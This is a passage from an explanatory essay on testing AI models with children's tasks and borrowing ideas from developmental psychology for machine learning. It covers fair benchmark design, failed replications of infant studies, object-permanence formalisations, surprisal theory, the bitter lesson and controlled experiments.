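Fair instructions give people and models an equal chance to understand the task, which may require different wording for each. In KiVA, people had a practice question with feedback, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed it three times. Neither two solved examples nor wording suitable for a three-year-old helped the models. But in Tan and colleagues' preliminary tests, the smallest Qwen model scored anywhere from 48 to 84 per cent on vocabulary, depending on the prompt. A researcher who tried only one prompt could have blamed the model's vocabulary for a low score caused by the instructions.

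The questions also have to be new to the test-taker. KiVA became part of a computer-vision competition in 2025 (Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026). *A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA-ICCV Challenge* (jsalvasoler, 2025) describes the second-placed entry, a network with only 22.7 million parameters. It scored 100 per cent on the level meant for children and 95.9 per cent overall, but it had trained on about 1.3 million examples, nearly all of them generated with KiVA's own code. The network learned one kind of puzzle very well, but its score doesn't show that it could work out an unfamiliar one, as a three-year-old does who passes after one practice question. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private to make such preparation harder.

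Researchers need to examine a machine's errors before deciding which ability it lacks. Guo and colleagues attributed 53 per cent of the failures in their test to misreading something visible, 41 per cent to wrong inferences about what was not shown, and only 5 per cent to faulty logic. A low score on their social questions could therefore come from overlooking a gesture as well as from misunderstanding people.

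Finally, people and models should be judged by the same standard. In 8 per cent of wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, a model solved the familiar version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. People made such mistakes too. When Kelly and colleagues asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty. Calling such a mistake carelessness in a person but proof of missing understanding in a model would be inconsistent.

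The human score of 90.8 per cent is also higher because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of four people had answered correctly. People got 80.3 per cent right before this and later checks. People did not take the stricter test, but they would solve only about 0.908¹⁶ = 21 per cent of the groups if their errors were independent, and about 91 per cent if the errors all fell in the same groups. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4 per cent is above this range. Claude Opus 5.5's 63 per cent is within it, so it could be better or worse than a person's score.

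## Why psychological theories are hard to turn into training methods

Researchers can use a children's task to test any machine. To train a machine the way children learn, however, an engineer needs a psychological finding that is true and an explanation of its mechanism that is precise enough to program. Even then, what helps a child may not help a machine that has far more data and a different kind of memory.

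### Findings that shrink or disappear

Adults in many cultures speak to babies in a high, melodic voice, which psychologists call infant-directed speech. Babies prefer it to the way adults talk to each other. A 2012 analysis of 34 experiments estimated this preference at *d* = 0.67, the difference between infants' average looking times for the two kinds of speech divided by the standard deviation of those times.

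*Quantifying Sources of Variability in Infancy Research Using the Infant-Directed-Speech Preference* (ManyBabies Consortium, 2020) reports a repeat of the experiment in 67 laboratories with 2,329 infants aged 3 to 15 months. The infants saw a plain image, such as a checkerboard, while they heard recordings of North American mothers talking either to their baby or to an adult. They preferred the speech directed at babies, but the effect size, *d* = 0.35, was only about half the earlier figure of 0.67. The number of infants needed to detect an effect grows as 1/*d*², so a study of this preference needs (0.67/0.35)² ≈ 3.7 times as many infants as the earlier figure implied.

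Zettersten, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication*, then corrected errors in the 2012 analysis, added newer studies, and also got 0.35. The agreement is reassuring, but the preference was stronger in older infants in the 67 laboratories, while age made no difference in the published studies. An engineer would want to know which result is right, because a preference that grows with age may come from experience, while one that is strong from the start may be inborn.

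In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga". They then played new syllables that either kept the pattern ("wo fe wo") or broke it ("wo fe fe"). Fifteen of 16 infants listened longer when the pattern changed. Marcus argued that simple recurrent networks like Elman's could not learn such a rule, because they have no way to represent "the first syllable, whatever it is". Engineers have since made progress on the problem with a network, described by Zaadnoordijk and colleagues, that uses "delay lines", fixed connections that carry earlier inputs forward unchanged.

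*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ability in 839 infants at 30 laboratories and found strong evidence that they did not respond differently to the two patterns. It used new recordings, but *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) had already tested 96 infants with the original recordings and also found no difference. *Stability in Infant Rule‐Learning?* (Wagner, Wermelinger and colleagues, 2026) retested some of the ManyBabies infants six months later, and they still showed no sign of having learned the rule.

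These failures do not prove that infants cannot learn such rules. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference. Some earlier rule-learning experiments found that infants preferred the new pattern, and others found that they preferred the familiar one. A group split evenly between the two preferences would show no average difference in looking time. McMillan and colleagues also report that larger samples have not made measurements of individual infants more consistent.

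These doubts matter because engineers look to infant research for a reason to try one design before thousands of others, and a finding that fails to replicate does not provide one. The best reply is that a design can work even if the psychology behind it is wrong. For example, a network with delay lines can learn a pattern whatever infants do, but engineers would still need another reason to try that network first.

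Infant research also samples few cultures. *Some culture is hiding in plain sight in research on child development* (Stengelin, 2026) cites an estimate that over 90 per cent of publications on child development come from North America, Europe, Australia or New Zealand. Sixty of the 67 laboratories in the speech study were in Europe or North America, and none were in Africa. Tsui, Carstensen and colleagues have since tested 200 infants at six African sites (*Exploring Variation in Infants' Preference for Infant-directed Speech*, 2026). These infants looked about 6 per cent longer during infant-directed speech, a preference not significantly different from that of comparable infants in the earlier study.

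Other findings vary more between cultures. Stengelin reports that children in subsistence communities with little formal schooling over-imitate considerably less, and that in some societies children pass false-belief tasks much later than age four. If over-imitation depends on upbringing, an engineer who wants it in a machine should start with the training data and the teacher rather than the machine's initial state.

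### From a sentence to an algorithm

Suppose psychologists all agreed that infants treat objects as permanent. An engineer could build that assumption into a machine's architecture, its objective or its training data.

In the architectural version, the network has a separate memory for each object and no way to delete one. PLATO, the network that received an outline of every object, came fairly close to this. In the version that changes the objective, the network is a general one, but training penalises it for losing track of a hidden object. If *p* is the probability the network gives to the object still being there, the training program minimises

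prediction error − λ log *p*,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the data version, the engineer changes only what the network sees, adding videos in which things go out of sight and come back. The extra training on balls in boxes that helped V-JEPA 2 was of this kind.

All three networks would pass a simple test of object permanence, but they would react differently to a strange world. Let *r* be the share of cases in the training data in which a hidden object really is still there. If the prediction error is the usual logarithmic one, the network that learns from data alone settles at *p* = *r*. The penalty changes this to

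*p* = (*r* + λ)/(1 + λ),

and a network that cannot delete objects always has *p* = 1. With λ = 1, the networks would believe that a hidden object is still there with these probabilities:

| Where the engineer puts permanence | Hidden objects persist 90% of the time | Hidden objects persist 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 100% | 100% |
| Objective | 95% | 55% |
| Data | 90% | 10% |

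Nobody can test the versions by raising a baby in a world where hidden toys usually vanish, but they also make predictions for ordinary conditions. In the architectural version, a network with eight object memories should fail when it has to track a ninth object. It should also have trouble with soap bubbles and melting ice, which really do disappear. A network that learned from videos may fail when an object stays hidden for longer than it did in any of them.

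The original sentence gives no reason to prefer any of these versions, so an experiment with one reveals little about the others. The sentence is still useful because it rules out every network that predicts from the current picture alone. Writing the versions down also gives psychologists rival predictions to test on infants.

Even a theory with an equation can leave too much open. According to surprisal theory, a word is harder to read when it is less expected:

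difficulty = −*a* log *q* + *b*,

where *q* is the probability that some language model gives the word in its context, *a* is a positive constant, and *b* can depend on the preceding words. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, proves that some language model will fit almost any pattern of difficulty. If two possible next words have difficulties 1 and 3, one can choose probabilities in proportion to e⁻¹ and e⁻³, which gives 88 and 12 per cent. The negative logarithms are then 0.13 and 2.13, which differ by exactly 2, as the difficulties do.

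The theory therefore predicts nothing until a researcher chooses a language model for some independent reason, such as what is known about readers' memory. For two decades researchers mostly assumed that the right model was the one that best predicted text. This made the theory testable, but the evidence Cotterell reviews now counts against the assumption. As models get larger, they match people's reading times better up to a point, and then worse.

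### Explanations from evolution

Cotterell compares this problem with an old complaint about natural selection. If "fitness" means having many offspring, then "survival of the fittest" means only that those who reproduce most reproduce most. Philosophers answered by defining fitness as a tendency to reproduce that follows from an organism's body and behaviour in its surroundings. A biologist can then predict that thick fur will help in a cold valley before counting any offspring.

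Explanations of mental traits often lack this independence. A narrow pelvis, the benefits of learning before acting and the value of protected exploration could each explain why human babies are helpless for so long, and nobody can rerun human evolution to find out which does.

Such accounts can be tested when they predict something beyond the trait they were meant to explain. The pelvis explanation made such a prediction, and the comparison of brain development across mammals counted against it. Cultural differences can also provide a test, since a trait that appears only where children go to school is unlikely to be a fixed adaptation. A computer simulation can show that a trait could have evolved under certain conditions, but not that it did. If the programmer adjusted the fitness function until the trait appeared, the argument is circular in the way Cotterell describes.

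Engineers can often ignore disputes about why babies are born helpless. They can test directly whether a robot learns better if it watches for a long time before it first moves. The explanation matters when it is their only reason to expect a benefit. If babies are born helpless because the mother's pelvis limits the size of a newborn's head, their helplessness is no reason to delay a robot's first movements.

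### Human limits and machine limits

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, suggests a way to judge which human traits a machine might need. He traces much of human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication, and argues that machines should need the same traits when they face the same limits.

| Human limit | How people cope | When a machine has the same limit |
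|---|---|---|
| Less than a million hours of experience in a lifetime | Strong biases that allow learning from few examples | Data are scarce, as in particle physics, or a program must adapt quickly to a new user |
| One brain of fixed capacity | Breaking problems into subgoals | An answer is needed quickly, as in driving |
| No way to copy the contents of one brain into another | Language, teaching and culture | Agents have to remain separate, or one of them is a person |

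Machines often don't have these limits. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on over 400 billion words or pieces of words, which would take someone more than 5,000 years to say aloud. A computer can solve a Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the answer in a huge table. The fastest people need about 50 moves, but their method fits in a short booklet and works through subgoals, such as completing one side.

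Human limits also make each other worse. Griffiths notes that if people could copy their memories to each other, a person's death might be less of a loss, because someone else would keep what that person had learned. Developers can copy a model along with what it has learned, so they have little reason to make one copy teach another by demonstration. A robot that learns from its owner still has to watch, however.

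This is a good way to find out why people have a trait, but it is less reliable for ruling traits out. For example, a neural network doesn't need a newborn's poor eyesight, yet networks trained on the simulated visual diet relied more on shape and were more robust to noise.

Griffiths also observes that people have to learn from the data they get, whereas an engineer can usually collect more. Collecting more data is often easier and more successful than designing a good inductive bias.

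### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) turned that observation into a general warning. He argues that building in human knowledge helps at first, but progress then stalls, and more general methods overtake this approach as computation gets cheaper.

Sutton's evidence comes from the history of AI. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves had similar success in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that designers should not build in simple ideas about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". The first three overlap with the core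 knowledge that psychologists attribute to infants.

Whether built-in knowledge loses its value depends on how it helps. Suppose a learner's error after *n* examples is 1/*n*, and consider three kinds of knowledge that would each halve the error at 1,000 examples:

| Effect of the built-in knowledge | Error | Reduction at 1,000 examples | Reduction at 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces 1,000 examples | 1/(*n* + 1,000) | 50% | 0.1% |
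| Makes every example count double | 1/(2*n*) | 50% | 50% |
| Makes learning speed up more with scale | 1/*n*¹·¹ | 50% | 75% |

Sutton's history is consistent with two possibilities. Knowledge built into a program may replace a fixed amount of experience, or it may do that and also prevent the program from learning something better. An experiment with 1,000 examples could not distinguish the two.

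*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites an opposite case from physics, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's work on networks that predict the forces between atoms. Some of these networks have a built-in symmetry, so rotating a molecule rotates the predicted forces with it. These networks kept their advantage as scale grew, and the rate of improvement with scale depended on the architecture. Symmetry is one of the ideas Sutton says not to build in. However, this symmetry is exact, while the regularities that infants seem to expect have exceptions such as the soap bubble.

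*The Illusion of Replacement* also criticizes both sides for arguing mostly by assertion and isolated examples. Sutton's argument relies on historical cases that he chose. They are impressive, but in chess and Go a program can generate unlimited practice for itself, which is possible in few other fields.

A common reply to Sutton is that a machine can learn its biases. He objects to building in what people have discovered, and wants designers to supply "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". An outer loop that learns a good starting state is such a method. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the related point that a pretrained network can have entirely different biases from one that starts from scratch. Under this approach, psychologists would no longer specify what the machine should know about objects, but they could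 still suggest which experiences the outer loop should provide and how to test the result.

Another reply is that some fields have too little data for general methods to work well. Language models are trained on text that people had already written for their own purposes. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that records of a robot touching, dropping and recovering things do not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator. Ordinary video is plentiful, but *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) notes that it rarely includes the forces or commands a robot would need to repeat an action. According to *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), large datasets can give robots a broad understanding of scenes and instructions, but turning that into stable movement on a particular body takes further work. Dupoux and colleagues add that even a larger training set cannot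 cover real life, which keeps changing and producing rare cases.

A good bias is more valuable when data are scarce, but it need not come from psychology. *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data* (2026) describes models trained only on data from abstract mathematical systems. The models had some success on robotic tasks without further training, and their accuracy rose as they were given more examples of a task. Models trained on simulated or real data did much better on tasks they had been trained on, but the abstractly trained models were more consistent. Their designers suggest that progress in robotics may depend less on the amount of physical data than developers now assume.

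### Traits that work only together

A child's learning abilities evolved together and develop together, so one of them may have no effect without the others. The GoalCycle3D agents, for example, learned to copy an expert's route only if they had a memory and were trained to predict where the expert was. An engineer who had added only the expert would have concluded that demonstrations don't help.

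Testing every combination of traits soon becomes impractical. An engineer can test ten traits one at a time in ten experiments, but there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations.

Parts of a machine can also become dependent on each other during training. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in small language models in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*. Each unit in a network adds up its inputs and passes the total through a fixed curve. Teney and colleagues let training choose the shape of these curves, using 64 numbers for each, then froze the curves and reused them in models with fresh weights. They trained over 6,000 models in total.

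If a single model learns its weights and its curves together, the curves can become so closely fitted to those weights that they are of little use to another model. Teney and colleagues therefore trained several models at once, with shared curves but separate weights, and started them at different times. The curves had to suit models at every stage of training, so they transferred better. Natural selection may work similarly, since sexual reproduction keeps combining each gene with different ones.

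Curves tuned on a dataset improved training on that dataset in all seven cases. Curves tuned on ordinary English also worked fairly well for mathematics, but those tuned on mathematics made models worse at English. Tuned curves also helped specialised models more, raising accuracy by 3.5 to 7.5 per cent in models that learned only one kind of mathematical question, compared with 1.3 per cent in models that learned many kinds. A bias that helps with one childhood skill could hinder a model that has to learn many skills.

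The models had only 40 to 120 million parameters. The gains in mathematics persisted when Teney and colleagues used deeper networks and more data, but they leave open whether much larger language models would benefit. Larger models may already learn from their data what small models have to be given.

Engineers can deal with dependence between traits by adding several at once, or by letting an outer loop adjust the rest of the system to the new trait, although every candidate then needs its own training run. They should be careful about using dependence to explain failures. The images and conversation that failed to help BabyLM networks might have worked in a learner with other childlike abilities, but one could say the same of any feature borrowed from human development that fails. The explanation deserves attention only if its defenders name the missing ability and show that adding it makes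 the borrowed feature work.

### Judging an import

These difficulties suggest an order for examining any proposal to borrow from psychology. One such proposal is that a machine would learn to recognise spoken words sooner if it heard infant-directed speech.

A useful first step is to state the claim about the machine and compare it with what psychologists measured. The 67 laboratories showed that infants like to listen to this kind of speech, but the proposal requires that a learner need fewer hours of it than of other speech to learn words.

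The evidence that infants prefer infant-directed speech is stronger than the evidence that it helps them learn. A large replication and a test in Africa both found the preference. In some experiments, infants also found and remembered words better in infant-directed speech. But Tsui and colleagues cite work on a community where children hear very little of it and still reach language milestones at about the usual ages. In a follow-up to the ManyBabies study, the strength of an infant's preference did not predict later vocabulary, though McMillan and colleagues warn that this result is hard to interpret because the preference measure is unreliable for individual infants. The evidence justifies only a cheap experiment for now.

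The engineer then writes a formal version of the theory and states what result would count against it. The engineer could train a model on recordings of speech to infants, or on ordinary recordings with more weight given to errors in high-pitched passages. If the benefit comes from short, simple sentences, only the first method should help, but if it comes from the melody, both should.

The control must differ from the new method only in the idea under test. Here the comparison network should train on recordings of the same mothers talking to adults, with the same number of hours and a similar vocabulary. A third network could train on the infant-directed recordings with the pitch flattened. Teney and colleagues used this type of control when they tuned their curves on text with scrambled word order. Those curves worked very poorly, which showed that the useful ones had captured more than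 word frequency.

A fair comparison also gives both methods the same number of attempts. The best of 20 runs of a single method will on average score 1.9 standard deviations above that method's mean by luck. An engineer who tries 20 versions of the new idea and runs the old method once will often find an improvement that isn't there. Teney and colleagues guarded against this by running their ordinary networks with many random starting points.

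The final step is to repeat the comparison with larger networks and at least three amounts of data, each ten times the previous one. If the advantage holds or grows, the idea is worth trying in a full-sized system. If it shrinks towards zero, infant-directed speech has only substituted for more ordinary recordings. It could still help with a language that has few recordings, but a developer with a million hours of speech can do without it.
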